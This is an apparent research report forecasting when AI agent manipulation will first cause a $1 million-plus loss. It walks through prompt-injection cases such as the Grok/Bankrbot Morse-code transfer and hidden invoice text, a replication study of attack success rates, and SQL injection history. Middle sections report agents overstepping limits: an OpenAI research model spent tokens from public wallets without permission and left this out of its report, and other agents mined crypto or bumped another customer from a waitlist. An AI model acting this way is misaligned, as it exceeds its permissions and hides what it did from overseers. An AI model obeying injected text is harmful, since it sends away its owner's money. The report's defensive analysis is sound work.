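# Forecasting the first large financial loss from AI agent manipulation

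## What would count as the first large loss

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. It can pay a bill, sign a cryptocurrency transfer or run code on a server. A chatbot runs on the same kind of model but only gives advice, which a person can ignore. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a government cyber security agency, describes agents as working towards goals over time with limited human oversight, within constraints and permissions that humans set.

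Agents read a lot of text that their users did not write, such as web pages, emails and invoices. An outsider who controls some of that text can sometimes make an agent act against its user or owner. This is called agent manipulation, whether the outsider plants instructions, puts false entries into the agent's stored memory ("poisoned memory") or persuades it. It has already caused modest losses. According to the OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), an attacker used a message in Morse code to make two linked agents, Grok and Bankrbot, send away tokens worth $150,000 to $200,000. Forecasting the first large loss means estimating when a much larger loss will happen and how large it will be. The forecast must define such a loss, because news reports and security vendors already use similar words for quite different events.

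### Instructions and data

Suppose a company's agent pays its suppliers. An attacker sends an invoice that looks ordinary on screen but contains hidden text asking for payment to another account. If the agent complies, the money goes to the attacker. *A2AS* (2025), a proposal for securing agents, gives this example and adds that staff cannot be relied on to check every invoice when there are many.

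A human clerk who found the line would know that a supplier's paperwork has no authority over the company's payment rules, but a language model can't reliably recognize this. The developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the text of the invoice all enter the model as a single input, and *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, attributes the weakness to combining them. Prompt injection is text planted by an attacker that the model treats as an instruction. It is indirect when it arrives in a page, email or file that the agent reads, so the attacker needs no access to the agent.

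In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains why the problem is fundamental. A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, and nothing in that process separates data from instructions. Developers try to add the separation afterwards by labelling each stretch of text with its source and training the model to give the labels different weight.

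Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how reliably models distinguish text by such labels. They trained simple classifiers to identify a text's label from a model's internal activity, then gave the models text whose style didn't match its label. The internal activity mostly reflected the style, so text that sounded like a user's request registered as one even when its label marked it as outside material. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the attack success rate (the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wants) rose from 2% where this confusion was weakest to 70% where it was strongest.

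Experts disagree about how much of this better training can fix. David C thinks prompt injection may never be fully fixed and advises developers to use ordinary, non-AI safeguards to limit what the system can do. Newer models resist it much better. Willison (2026), a programmer who follows the subject closely on a personal blog, reports a test commissioned by the AI company Anthropic in which none of 720 attempts worked against its latest models, and asks for more independent confirmation. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public competition in which at least one attack succeeded against each of 13 leading models. Both results can be true because training lowers the odds that any one attempt succeeds, but an attacker can make many attempts.

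### From planted text to missing money

A successful injection is still some way from a loss. Five things have to go wrong in sequence:

1. The attacker's text reaches the agent.
2. The agent obeys it.
3. The agent has authority to move something of value.
4. No check stops the action.
5. The victim does not get the money back.

Getting text in front of an agent can cost very little. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) describe sending €0.02 to a customer of the digital bank Bunq, with planted text in the payment description. When the customer asked the bank's assistant about recent transactions, it read the description and displayed a fake request to log in again. The demonstration misled the customer but did not go as far as a transfer, and the bank has since fixed the flaw. Real attackers are also planting text for agents to read. Mascellino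 (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to push agents into making crypto payments.

Authority varies far more from one agent to another. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents in commerce, sorts it into four levels. An agent at level 0 only advises. At level 1 it executes types of transaction that a person has approved beforehand, within strict limits. At level 2 it handles a broad range of transactions under a policy, and people review them periodically. At level 3 it runs a portfolio or a financial operation with no human oversight of single transactions. Exposure is the money that agents can move without a person approving each action, and it caps the loss. One agent with a $500 limit cannot lose $1 million, but two thousand such agents could. Official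 advice in ASD's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) pushes exposure down for now by presenting agents as a way to automate repetitive, well-defined, low-risk tasks.

The checks are weaker than they look. *GreyZone* (2026) tested the invoice attack on a banking assistant by planting a note in the invoice. In one run the assistant chose the attacker's payee over the real vendor, selected a payment method, and then asked the user to confirm, as its standing instructions required. The only remaining safeguard was the chance that the user would notice the wrong payee. Willison describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers of a coding agent. The experimenters replaced one routine permission request with a plainly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. People may check a payment more carefully than a line of code, but the refusal rate is low enough that a confirmation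 button should not count as a barrier by itself.

In Google's Agent Payments Protocol, cryptographically signed mandates protect the execution of a payment. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) points out that they do not protect the reasoning that produced the mandate, so a payment can be formally valid and still be the one the attacker wanted. A bank can sometimes freeze or recall a transfer afterwards, but a blockchain transfer is usually final.

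The chance that one attempt ends in a large loss is the product of the chances at each link, each taken on the condition that the earlier links have already failed:

P(loss) = P(reached) × P(obeyed) × P(authority) × P(unchecked) × P(unrecovered)

Multiplying invented figures of 0.5, 0.02, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8 gives 0.00024, or about one in 4,000. At that rate, ten thousand attempts would produce 2.4 large losses on average. In practice the figures are probably correlated, since an owner who gives an agent authority over millions is also more likely to guard it well. If so, multiplying averages from unrelated agents would overstate the risk.

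### Four tests

A forecast is only useful if people can agree afterwards whether the event happened. A loss counts as a large loss from agent manipulation if it passes four tests:

1. An outside party manipulated the agent.
2. The loss would not have happened without the manipulation.
3. The amount, after subtracting whatever the victim recovered, is above a stated threshold.
4. A credible source confirms the first three points.

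The theft from Step Finance, a crypto finance platform, shows why the first two conditions matter. Attackers drained its treasury at the end of January 2026. Tom's Hardware's *$40 million worth of crypto stolen from Step Finance* reports a first outside estimate of $28.9 million, a later company figure of about $40 million, and the company's explanation that the attackers had compromised executives' devices. *AI Agents Expose Critical Crypto Wallet Security Gaps*, a much weaker source, lists the theft among losses from flaws in AI agent infrastructure. By the company's account, the attackers did not need to deceive an agent, so the theft does not count. Under a looser definition that includes infrastructure flaws, a $10 million loss would already have happened.

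The third test needs a valuation date because crypto token prices change quickly. *Six Crypto AI Agent Heists* values one agent's February 2026 transfer at about $250,000 when it happened and about $441,000 in the following days, after the token's price rose. The value at the time of transfer is the better measure because later price changes are unrelated to the manipulation. For the fourth test, a court filing, a regulator's finding or a detailed statement by the victim is stronger evidence than a blog post from a company that sells protection.

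### Why there is no single date

Three thresholds cover most of what people mean by a "large" loss: $1 million, $10 million and $100 million. A million dollars is a serious loss for a small firm and a minor one for a big bank, while $100 million would be a major theft even by the standards of crypto. Each threshold has its own first date, so a forecast of "the first large loss" is ambiguous unless it states the threshold. Any loss that passes a higher threshold also passes the lower ones, so a higher threshold can't be passed before a lower one. For the same reason, the probability of a $100 million loss by the end of any given year can't exceed the probability of a $1 million loss by then.

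The date is ambiguous in another way, because the victim may notice the loss weeks after the money moves, and the public may hear of it later still. The natural date for the loss is the day the money moved, though a forecaster can only learn of the loss when it becomes public.

It also makes sense to add up thefts from many victims when one attacker uses one method. If an attacker takes $200 from each of 10,000 people, for example, that would count as a single $2 million loss. Otherwise an attack on ordinary consumers could grow very large without ever counting as a large loss.

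### What falls outside the definition

The biggest sums in the news come from criminals who use AI as a tool. OECD's *AI-Driven Attacks Fuel Major Crypto Thefts in 2026* (2026) counts over $600 million stolen in crypto hacks that year and describes groups linked to North Korea using AI to make deepfakes, deceive staff and find software flaws. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, likewise distinguishes the security of agents from the use of agents to attack others. A case would count, though, if an attacker's AI manipulated a victim's agent. The manipulator need not be a person. Willison quotes a report from the UK's AI Security Institute in which an agent planned a prompt injection against other coding agents during a test in July 2026.

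Agents also lose money through their own mistakes. A single mistake by an agent connected to a brokerage account can cause an immediate loss, as Fortune (2026) notes. Such accidents belong in a separate forecast because they have a different cause. Their number depends on how reliable the models are and how much work people give them. Manipulation also depends on how hard attackers try, and they will probably try harder as the money within reach grows.

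Agents can also overstep with no attacker present. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes a case that OpenAI disclosed. On 26 June 2026, an internal research model was assigned to get a crypto trading app running on a test version of the Ethereum network. It had no funded wallet and no permission to spend tokens. After failing to obtain free test tokens, it wrote a script that checked 362 wallet addresses whose recovery phrases (in effect, passwords) were public, found one with enough tokens, and paid the fees from it. Its logged reasoning was that this was acceptable because the phrase was public and the tokens had no cash value. The model's final report omitted the spending, which OpenAI found only in an audit on 25 September.

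This incident fails the first and third tests because no outsider steered the model and almost nothing of value changed hands, although the headline calls it a robbery. It would still fail the first test if real money had been at stake. Two other incidents also fail the first test because no outsider steered the agent. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* reports that an agent called ROME used computing power meant for its own training to mine cryptocurrency. ASD (2026) reported in August that an agent removed another customer from a waiting list to get its user what the user had asked for.

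Finally, the loss should exclude falls in market value. The security company NeuralTrust notes that the price of the stolen token swung for a while after the Grok and Bankrbot theft. If a thief takes $200,000 of a token and the token's total market value then drops by $20 million, the loss from the manipulation is $200,000. The $20 million is a loss on paper for the token's holders, and much of it may return within a week.

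### Theft and the costs that follow it

Some real costs are hard to classify. A direct loss is value that the agent itself sent away or spent, while consequential losses, such as clean-up, lawsuits, fines and downtime, come afterwards. In NIST's tests, hijacked agents downloaded and ran a stranger's program or sent out a user's files. Neither action moves money, but either could lead to costs far larger than the losses from most thefts.

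An attack can cause a direct loss even if the attacker gains nothing. Tech Times' *AI Agents Can Be Tricked Into Burning Cash* (2026) reports on a study in which attackers drew agents into long chains of needless tool use. The agents still finished their tasks, but the cost of a single query, which the agent's owner pays, rose by up to 658 times.

The first large loss is easier to verify if only direct losses count. A bank statement or blockchain record shows how much left the account, whereas estimates of consequential loss arrive late and often come from parties to a lawsuit, who have reasons to overstate or understate them. A broader version that includes consequential loss is also worth forecasting, and must be at least as likely by any given date.

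### Three forecasting terms

An event that has never happened has no record to extrapolate from, so forecasters start with a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to supply a starting estimate. Here the obvious candidates are earlier types of computer attack and fraud. The base rate is how often, or how soon, the event happened within that class. If four out of ten earlier attack types had caused a $1 million loss within five years of first publication (an invented figure), the base rate would be 40% in five years. Much of the argument is over which cases belong in the class, because a different choice can change the estimate substantially.

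The hazard rate is the chance that the event happens in a given period if it has not happened yet. With a constant hazard of 20% a year, the chance of getting through three years without the event is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, so the chance that it happens in that time is about 49%. A hazard that climbs from 10% to 20% to 30% gives nearly the same total, about 50%, but puts more of the probability in the last year. A changing hazard is more realistic for agent manipulation, because growing exposure and interest from attackers can raise the rate while better models and safeguards can lower it.

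## Losses recorded so far

No public case up to early December 2026 passes all four tests for a large loss, even at the lowest threshold of $1 million. The best-documented theft by manipulation is the Grok and Bankrbot case of May 2026, in which the attacker took tokens worth less than $200,000 and returned most of them. Lists of AI agent exploits include larger losses, but these have other causes or no traceable source.

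### Freysa and AIXBT

In November 2024 the developers of an agent called Freysa gave it a pot of cryptocurrency, told it never to release the money, and charged the public to argue with it. According to The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge*, the first message cost $10, each further message cost 0.78% more, and 70% of the fees went into the pot. The player p0pular.eth won $47,316.05 with the 482nd message, telling Freysa that its function for approving transfers handled incoming money and then offering a $100 donation. Freysa tried to accept the donation by calling the function, which sent the player the whole pot.

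Players of a game tried to persuade Freysa, an AI agent, to transfer a prize pool of about $47,000. Only one of their 482 messages worked, although Willison notes in *0xfreysa/agent* that anyone could read the game's source code and Freysa's standing instructions. The low success rate was enough because 195 players kept trying. But the developers had agreed to lose the money by offering it as a prize, so the case does not meet the test of manipulation against an owner. OECD's *AI Bot Freysa Manipulated to Transfer $47K Prize Pool* (2024) still classes it as a realised incident with harm to property, so a simple count from that catalogue would include this game.

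AIXBT, an agent that comments on crypto markets, lost 55.5 ETH (Ethereum's currency) on 18 March 2025. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1003* values the loss at about $106,200 and reports that an attacker got into the agent's control panel at 2 a.m. and queued two prompts ordering the transfer. According to The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025), the maintainer also blamed a breach of the control panel, and the team then paused the panel and moved the agent's keys.

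The attacker gave AIXBT false instructions through the channel its operators used, so the agent could not tell them from real ones. According to *Six Crypto AI Agent Heists*, someone with this access could have drained the wallet directly. The weak point was the login, and a program without a language model would have been just as exposed. The case therefore fails both the manipulation test and the causation test.

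### Lobstar Wilde

The loss by the agent Lobstar Wilde is harder to classify because it began with a stranger's request for money. The programmer Nik Pash had given the agent a wallet with $50,000, an account on X and freedom to spend. On 22 February 2026, someone on X asked it for 4 SOL, the Solana network's currency, worth about $320, to treat an uncle's tetanus infection. The agent sent all the tokens it held of a cryptocurrency that bore its name, about 52 million.

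There are two explanations for the amount. MEXC's *AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde may have "gifted" $250,000* (2026) reports speculation that the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens but made a unit error, misreading data from a trading service by a factor of 1,000. The owner, writing as pashpashpash, attributes the amount to lost memory in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*. The agent's session had crashed because of an overlong tool name, and the new session had no record of the tokens that the coin's creator had given the agent days earlier. The agent bought about $300 worth for the stranger, then checked its balance and mistook the whole balance for that purchase. The owner's account is probably the better one because the owner could read the agent's logs.

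The loss was mostly an accident. The agent regularly gave a few hundred dollars to people who begged, which its owner knew and found amusing. The stranger's story can account for about $300 of the loss, and the agent's own error for the rest. The owner considered and ruled out a prompt injection or other exploit.

The tokens were worth about $250,000 at market prices when they were transferred, but MEXC reports that the recipient got only about $40,000 for them because there were few buyers. A forecast question that could be decided by the loss of a thinly traded token should specify whether the loss is measured at the market price or by what the token could be sold for.

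### Grok and Bankr

Grok, the chatbot of the company xAI, had a crypto wallet because the trading service Bankr creates one for every X account that interacts with it. Whoever controls the account controls the wallet. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reconstructs how the attacker used this on 4 May 2026:

1. Grok's wallet received a Bankr membership token, which reportedly widened its transfer privileges.
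2. The attacker posted a message on X that contained Morse code.
3. Grok translated the code in a public reply, which now contained a plain English order to Bankr's agent, Bankrbot, to send 3 billion DRB tokens to the attacker.
4. Bankrbot treated Grok's reply as an order from the wallet's owner and sent the tokens.

The flaw was that Bankrbot accepted anything Grok posted as a payment order. Grok had only translated a text, and Bankrbot followed the order because it trusted Grok's account. Bankr's developer told users that an earlier version of Bankrbot had ignored Grok's replies to prevent this, but that the block was lost when the team rewrote the agent. Forecasts should account for the fact that an ordinary software update can raise the risk from a known attack again.

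BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* values the tokens at about $174,000 and quotes Bankr's statement that a prompt injection caused the transfer. The statement is good evidence because the company had little reason to invent a flaw in its own product. Bankr's developer announced that 80% of the funds had been returned, which would put the net loss at about $35,000. The token's holders objected to the announcement's friendly tone and called the case a theft. *How Grok got prompt-injected* (Rivera Campos, 2026) reports that the attacker returned the money only after the holders had identified him or her. A more careful attacker would probably have kept all of it, so the gross figure is a better guide to how much the method can steal.

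A second attack on Bankr users followed later in 2026. Yellow's *Bankr Halts Trading After 14 Wallets Lose $150K To AI Attack* reports that the founder of the security company SlowMist blamed the trust between Grok and Bankrbot. However, Bankr told victims that the attacker might have their seed phrases, the master passwords to their wallets, in which case this may have been a theft of credentials rather than manipulation of an agent. The headline puts the loss at $150,000, while SlowMist counted about $440,000 at three addresses linked to the attacker, though some of that money could have come from elsewhere. Even the higher figure, totaled across all 14 wallets, is less than half the $1 million threshold.

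### The cases against the four tests

The table includes Step Finance because it is the only loss here above $1 million.

| Case | Value when moved | Returned | Outsider manipulated the agent | Manipulation caused the loss | Net loss above $1 million | Credible confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freysa, November 2024 | $47,316 | None (prize) | By invitation | Yes | No | Yes |
| AIXBT, March 2025 | About $106,000 | None known | No, control panel breached | No | No | Yes, of the breach |
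| Step Finance, January 2026 | About $40 million | About $4.7 million | No | No | Yes | Yes, of the theft |
| Lobstar Wilde, February 2026 | About $250,000 | None | At most a begging message | For about $300 | No | Yes, from the owner |
| Grok and Bankr, May 2026 | $155,000 to $200,000 | About 80% | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, from Bankr |
| Bankr users, later in 2026 | $150,000 to $440,000 | None known | Unclear | Unclear | No | Accounts conflict |

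A search of news coverage from June to early December 2026 found no larger theft by manipulation, although a more thorough search might. No attacker manipulated the OpenAI research model that Grigera Naón wrote about in October. Mascellino's July article describes websites with hidden payment instructions, which are evidence of attempts but not of a large loss.

Software supply-chain attacks, in which criminals tamper with a program that other people then install, are harder to classify. For example, an attacker could plant instructions in a bug report that make a coding agent sorting those reports expose a publishing key, then use the key to release a tampered package that steals from everyone who installs it. The theft would depend on the manipulation, but the agent itself would not have sent any money, so the loss would be consequential and count only in the broader version of the forecast.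 The February 2026 package release for the coding tool Cline is a candidate for this category, but counting it would require evidence that users lost money. The loss would be direct if, for example, a tampered package made a victim's own agent pay the attacker.

### How false cases spread

*AI Agents Expose Critical Crypto Wallet Security Gaps* lists the Step Finance theft without any evidence that an AI agent took part. Step Finance traced the theft to its executives' devices. The security company Halborn concluded that the attackers had probably obtained private keys or installed malware that tricked executives into approving harmful transactions. Neither route involves an AI agent, so the theft does not belong in the list. Tom's Hardware quotes Step Finance's statement that it had recovered about $3.7 million in one group of assets and $1 million in others.

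Retellings have changed the AIXBT breach even more, turning a break-in at one control panel into two separate manipulations. PointGuard AI's *AI Trading Bot Manipulated Into Six-Figure Loss* states that the attackers tricked the agent with outside messages, without hacking or stolen credentials, which contradicts the maintainer's account. The same company's *ElizaOS AI Agent Tricked Into Sending 55 ETH* reports nearly the same loss but attributes it to an attack on the stored memory of ElizaOS, a framework for building crypto agents. Princeton researchers did demonstrate a memory attack on ElizaOS, but on a test network, according to *Six Crypto AI Agent Heists*.

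Grok's wallet is also said to have lost about $330,000 earlier, in March 2025. *Six Crypto AI Agent Heists* repeats this claim from a single secondary source and warns that it found no statement from Bankr. OECD's *Grok AI Breaks Free, Creates Crypto Tokens, Bankrbot Disables Interactions* (2025) covers the same month and records only that Grok had been launching tokens through Bankrbot, which then stopped responding to it. The entry notes no evidence of harm, so it confirms the block on Grok but leaves the $330,000 theft unsupported.

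The largest reported losses have the least evidence. One claim is that a hedge fund lost $47 million in March 2025 when fake news articles containing planted prompts triggered trades. Another is that JPMorgan disclosed a $12 million loss in August 2025 from an attack on its virtual assistant. The hedge fund is unnamed, the supposed JPMorgan disclosure comes without a link, and no filing, court record or company statement has surfaced for either loss. Both claims circulate alongside a figure of $2.3 billion for worldwide prompt injection losses in 2025, which would require a great many thefts that no incident catalogue lists. Either loss would pass the $10 million threshold if true, but without a primary source, a forecaster should count neither.

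Catalogue entries need the same care, because several listings of a theft may rest on one news story and so amount to one piece of evidence. The OECD's monitor labels its summaries as AI-generated. The AI Incident Database's entry on Grok and Bankr lists two articles, one of which is the blog post by Rivera Campos, whose employer sells tests for AI agents.

### A catalogue of 253 incidents

The most careful attempt to check such reports in bulk is *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, November 2026). It introduces ROGUE-AI, a system in which AI agents collect reports of agent incidents, compare each with the most detailed source available, and recreate many of the incidents as experiments. The paper counts events first reported between January 2025 and October 2026 in which an agent's action through a tool caused harm or achieved an attacker's goal.

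The search produced 253 incidents. Checks confirmed 168 as recorded and another 76 after a correction, usually to a number, a date or the name of a model, for a total of 244 verified incidents. Seven remained unconfirmed, and two contradicted their own sources. One of those two was a headline saying an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and attributed the deletion to human error. Because 30% of the records needed correction, an unchecked list is a poor basis for estimating a base rate.

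Of the verified incidents, 199 were eligible for rebuilding. The researchers left out cases in which the agent made no harmful choice, such as faults in a vendor's infrastructure. The eligible incidents divide by type of evidence:

- In 89, researchers demonstrated an attack on a product that was already on sale. Prompt injection accounts for 76 of these.
- In 72, real users or companies suffered harm. There was no attacker in 62 of these, and only 2 were prompt injections.
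- Another 28 came from tests by AI vendors, and 10 were attack campaigns described in threat reports.

Researchers have therefore shown many times that injection works on real products, but criminals have rarely caused known harm with it. There were two such cases in 22 months, or about one a year, counting losses of any size. The Grok and Bankr theft is presumably one of them. Language models assigned the labels, so these counts are somewhat uncertain. Another model relabelled the 72 real-world incidents without seeing the first labels, and for 66 of them it agreed with the first label on whether an attacker was present.

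Most of the growth in recorded incidents is in accidents. Wang and colleagues counted 13 eligible incidents without an attacker in 2025 and 77 between January and October 2026, while incidents with an attacker rose from 50 to 59. Only 10 of the 199 incidents involved payment or trading agents, compared with 67 for coding agents, and the most common real-world harm was lost data.

### Rebuilding the incidents

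A news story can blame the wrong cause, so Wang and colleagues tested the stated cause with a matched control. They built two offline copies of an incident that differ only in the hazard, meaning the feature that the report blames. For a prompt injection, the control has neutral text of the same length in place of the attacker's text. An agent then does the same task in both copies, and ordinary code inspects the final state of files, accounts and messages to decide whether harm occurred. The effect of the hazard is the difference between the two harm rates:

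effect = P(harm | hazard present) − P(harm | hazard removed)

OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna caused harm in 64 of 357 sessions with the hazard (17.9%) and in 1 of 549 without it (0.2%). The difference is 17.7 percentage points, so nearly all of the harm came from the hazard rather than the task itself.

The team made 108 such replications of 96 incidents and ran five models three times in each condition. Overall, the models caused harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1% of control sessions. The rates depend heavily on the kind of incident:

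| Model | Untrusted instructions | Untrusted components | No attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 7% | 49% | 20% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 9% | 73% | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 62% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 22% | 62% | 31% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 28% | 67% | 29% |

"Untrusted instructions" covers prompt injection through web pages, emails and similar text. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused no harm in 138 such sessions, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash caused harm in more than a quarter of such sessions. The chance of a loss therefore depends heavily on which model a company gives access to its money.

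Wang and colleagues found that incidents without an attacker caused more harm than prompt injection in all five models, although the gap was only one percentage point for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. This finding does not extend to all types of attack. Attacks through untrusted components, which are tools or packages that were malicious from the start or changed after the user approved them, succeeded against every model in about half of the sessions or more. GPT-5.6-luna ran a malicious add-on's installer in all three of its sessions. These results suggest that a thief targeting a well-defended model would be more likely to succeed with a malicious tool than with prompt injection.

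None of the five models repeated the wallet transfer by Lobstar Wilde or the transfer that Grok relayed. Both recurred only with Llama-3.1-8B, an older and much smaller model. Wang and colleagues conclude that current models no longer make these mistakes. This is encouraging for forecasting, but it is weaker evidence than it sounds.

The samples are small. Five models ran three sessions each, and with no harm in those 15 sessions, the true rate could still be as high as about 20%. GPT-5.6-luna ran another 60 sessions of the wallet transfer without harm, which lowers the upper bound for that model to about 6%. The five models did not include Grok, which had translated the real message only months earlier. The replication of Lobstar Wilde uses the unit error, so it reveals little about the memory loss that the owner describes.

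Published attacks also become less effective as models change. Across 12 replications of known injection exploits against real products, the five models caused harm in only 2 of 180 sessions, even though the planted text reached the model in most of the sessions with logs. Five of the 8 exploits the team reran on GPT-4.1-mini, an older model, still worked. However, a thief with a new target would write new text, and companies do not always replace an old model that works.

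The replications also tested defences. No model caused harm when a simulated user had to confirm each action, but that user approved only what the task had asked for. In the experiment that Willison described, most of the human testers approved a plainly dangerous command. Limits built into the tools, such as spending caps and lists of permitted recipients, cut harm to between 2% and 5% of sessions. Harm rose to between 10% and 43% when the team changed the attack to get around a particular limit.

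### Losses that never become public

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their catalogue probably over-represents incidents that people like to write about. Thefts from companies are likely to be the most under-represented. A firm whose agent pays a false invoice may never notice, or may record the loss as ordinary payment fraud without mentioning the agent. A bank can repay a customer and settle privately with the software supplier. In each case, no outsider could confirm that agent manipulation had caused a loss.

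Because some losses are kept secret, the first public case tends to come later than the first actual one. If each large loss independently has a 20% chance of becoming public (an invented figure), the first public case will on average be the fifth to occur. The absence of a confirmed $1 million loss is therefore only moderate evidence that none has happened. It is much better evidence for a forecast that counts only publicly confirmed losses, because secrecy affects both the existing record and the outcome being forecast.

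Blockchains distort the record in the opposite direction by making losses easier to see. All the individual thefts and accidents in the table involve cryptocurrency, where anyone can see a transfer and look up its value, and several of the agents also took instructions publicly on X. Some of this concentration may reflect real risk, because crypto agents often hold funds directly and their transfers are hard to reverse. But crypto's share of known cases surely overstates its share of all cases, by an amount that can't be estimated from the record. A forecast of the first confirmed loss should still give crypto extra weight, because a crypto theft is much more likely to become public.

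## Historical comparison: SQL injection and macro viruses

No loss above $1 million from AI agent manipulation has been confirmed, so a forecaster has to look at how long earlier kinds of attack took to cause one. SQL injection and macro viruses are technically very similar to prompt injection, because in both, software runs what should be data as instructions. For each, the relevant measure is the lag, the time from a stated starting point to the first loss above a threshold. SQL injection took about six years from its first public description to a documented theft of more than $1 million. Macro viruses took less than four years to cause damage on that scale, but the damage came from downtime and clean-up, not theft.

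### A two-line query

Many websites keep their records in a database and send it requests in a language called SQL. A page that looks up the owner of a phone number might send these two lines:

```
SELECT name FROM phonebook
WHERE number = 5551212
```

The site's programmer wrote everything except the number, which a visitor typed into a box. Suppose that a visitor types a number followed by a second command. The page pastes in whatever it gets, so the database receives this:

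```
SELECT name FROM phonebook
WHERE number = 5551212 SELECT * FROM cards
```

The database runs both commands, and the second one lists everything in a table of payment cards. Nothing in the text the database receives shows which part came from an outside user.

The first public description of SQL injection appeared in *NT Web Technology Vulnerabilities* (rain.forest.puppy, 1998), an article in the hacker magazine Phrack dated 25 December 1998. It covers Microsoft's SQL Server 6.5, the only database the author's group had tested. Quotation marks around a text value gave some protection, but an attacker could type a closing quotation mark, a new command and then two hyphens, which tell the database to ignore the rest of the line. A colleague had already reported the problem to Microsoft, which replied, according to the article, that it was not a problem and required no action.

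The same article's best advice for preventing the attack was to keep the query inside the database and pass the visitor's input to it as a parameter. Programmers now get the same protection from parameterised queries. The program sends the query with a gap in it, and the database works out what the query does before it looks at the value that fills the gap. If a visitor types a command into the phone number box, the database searches for that text as a phone number instead of running it.

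### Six years to the first million

Early break-ins caused little recorded financial damage. *How I hacked PacketStorm* (rain forest puppy, February 2000) explained how to get into a security website by sending SQL through its forum software. Another early target was the pet supplies chain Petco, where a hacker reached customers' card numbers. The US consumer protection agency, the FTC, alleged that Petco had stored the numbers as readable text while telling customers that it encrypted their information.

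The first well-documented loss above $1 million happened at CardSystems Solutions, which obtained approval for card payments for about 119,000 merchants. The FTC's complaint in *In the Matter of CardSystems Solutions, Inc.* (2006) describes the sequence. In September 2004 a hacker used SQL injection on the company's web application to install programs on its network. From November those programs sent out magnetic stripe data every four days. In early 2005 banks began to find several million dollars of purchases made with counterfeit cards, whose stripes matched the data CardSystems had stored. The lag from the Phrack article was therefore about six years, though an earlier theft may have stayed secret, which would make the true lag shorter.

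News coverage usually cited a much larger number. The Los Angeles Times' *CardSystems Settles Charges* reports 40 million vulnerable accounts, while the FTC's complaint refers to "tens of millions" of cards. Either way, the fraud that banks had found by early 2005 came to well under a dollar per exposed account. The number of stolen records is therefore a poor guide to the size of a loss, and a forecast question about financial loss should not use it as a substitute for a dollar figure.

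Heartland Payment Systems, a larger processor, suffered a much more expensive attack. The U.S. Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Albert Gonzalez* (2009), dates the SQL injection to 26 December 2007, nine years and a day after the Phrack article, and alleges the theft of more than 130 million card numbers. *Major International Hacker Pleads Guilty for Massive Attack*, the department's announcement of Gonzalez's guilty plea to attacks on several companies, referred only to tens of millions of cards.

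The costs are more certain than the number of cards compromised. By the end of 2010 Heartland had recorded $146.1 million in expenses from the breach and recovered $31.2 million from insurers, for a net cost of $114.9 million. Settlements made up $114.7 million of the gross figure, including $59.3 million to Visa and $34.8 million to MasterCard. The rest went mainly to lawyers, investigations and repairs. Heartland's net cost exceeds the $100 million threshold only if the definition of loss includes consequential loss. The settlements don't measure how much criminals stole with the Heartland cards.

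Later charges against a wider ring of hackers give a rough idea of the total losses. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Five Indicted in New Jersey for Largest Known Data Breach Conspiracy* describes more than 160 million stolen card numbers and hundreds of millions of dollars in losses. Dark Reading's *Feds Indict Five In Massive Credit-Card Data Breach Scheme* adds that most of the breaches began with SQL injection and that three victims reported losses of $300 million. These sums overlap with Heartland's, so adding them would double-count some of the damage.

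### Why the money came so late

A thief who broke into a website's database in 1999 usually found little worth stealing. It took years of growth in online business for card numbers to accumulate where a web page could reach them. CardSystems kept the full response to each payment request for up to 30 days, and its databases held as many as several million of these responses on a given day. Deborah Platt Majoras, then the FTC's chairman, said the company had no reason to keep this information.

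Besides stored data, thieves needed a way to turn card numbers into cash. Stored data can't be the whole explanation, because CardSystems had been keeping these records since 1998, the year of the Phrack article, and the theft did not happen until 2004. The Gonzalez indictment describes a market in which hackers split the stolen data into batches for wholesale, buyers distributed the batches further, and people at the end of the chain used the data in shops and at cash machines. Each stage needed people who trusted each other enough to do business, and each took a share.

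Getting from a web form to the card data also took a lot of work. Gonzalez and an accomplice picked targets from a list of Fortune 500 companies and visited shops to see which payment terminals they used. The group rented servers in several countries under false names and tested its malware against about 20 antivirus programs. At Heartland, the injection only gave the group access to the corporate network. According to *Heartland Payment Systems* (Cheney 2010), the intruders then spent almost six months trying to reach the separate payment network while hiding their activity. Once there, they captured card data as it moved through the system, so deleting old records would not have stopped them.

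An attacker who manipulates a payment agent can skip most of this. The agent already has authority to move money, and the attacker names the receiving account. In the theft from Grok's wallet, a single public message led straight to a transfer. This is a reason to expect a shorter lag for agents than for SQL injection. Only the delay from accumulation still applies, though exposure (the money agents can send without approval) now has to accumulate instead of card data.

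This comparison also depends on the chosen starting point. The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, so the attack was about four years old at the end of 2026. SQL injection had not caused a documented $1 million loss at that age either, so its history would lead a forecaster to expect no such loss from agents yet. But the language models of 2022 mostly produced text and had no wallets. Counting from when agents began to handle money would make the attack younger and move the end of a six-year lag later.

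### Documents that carried programs

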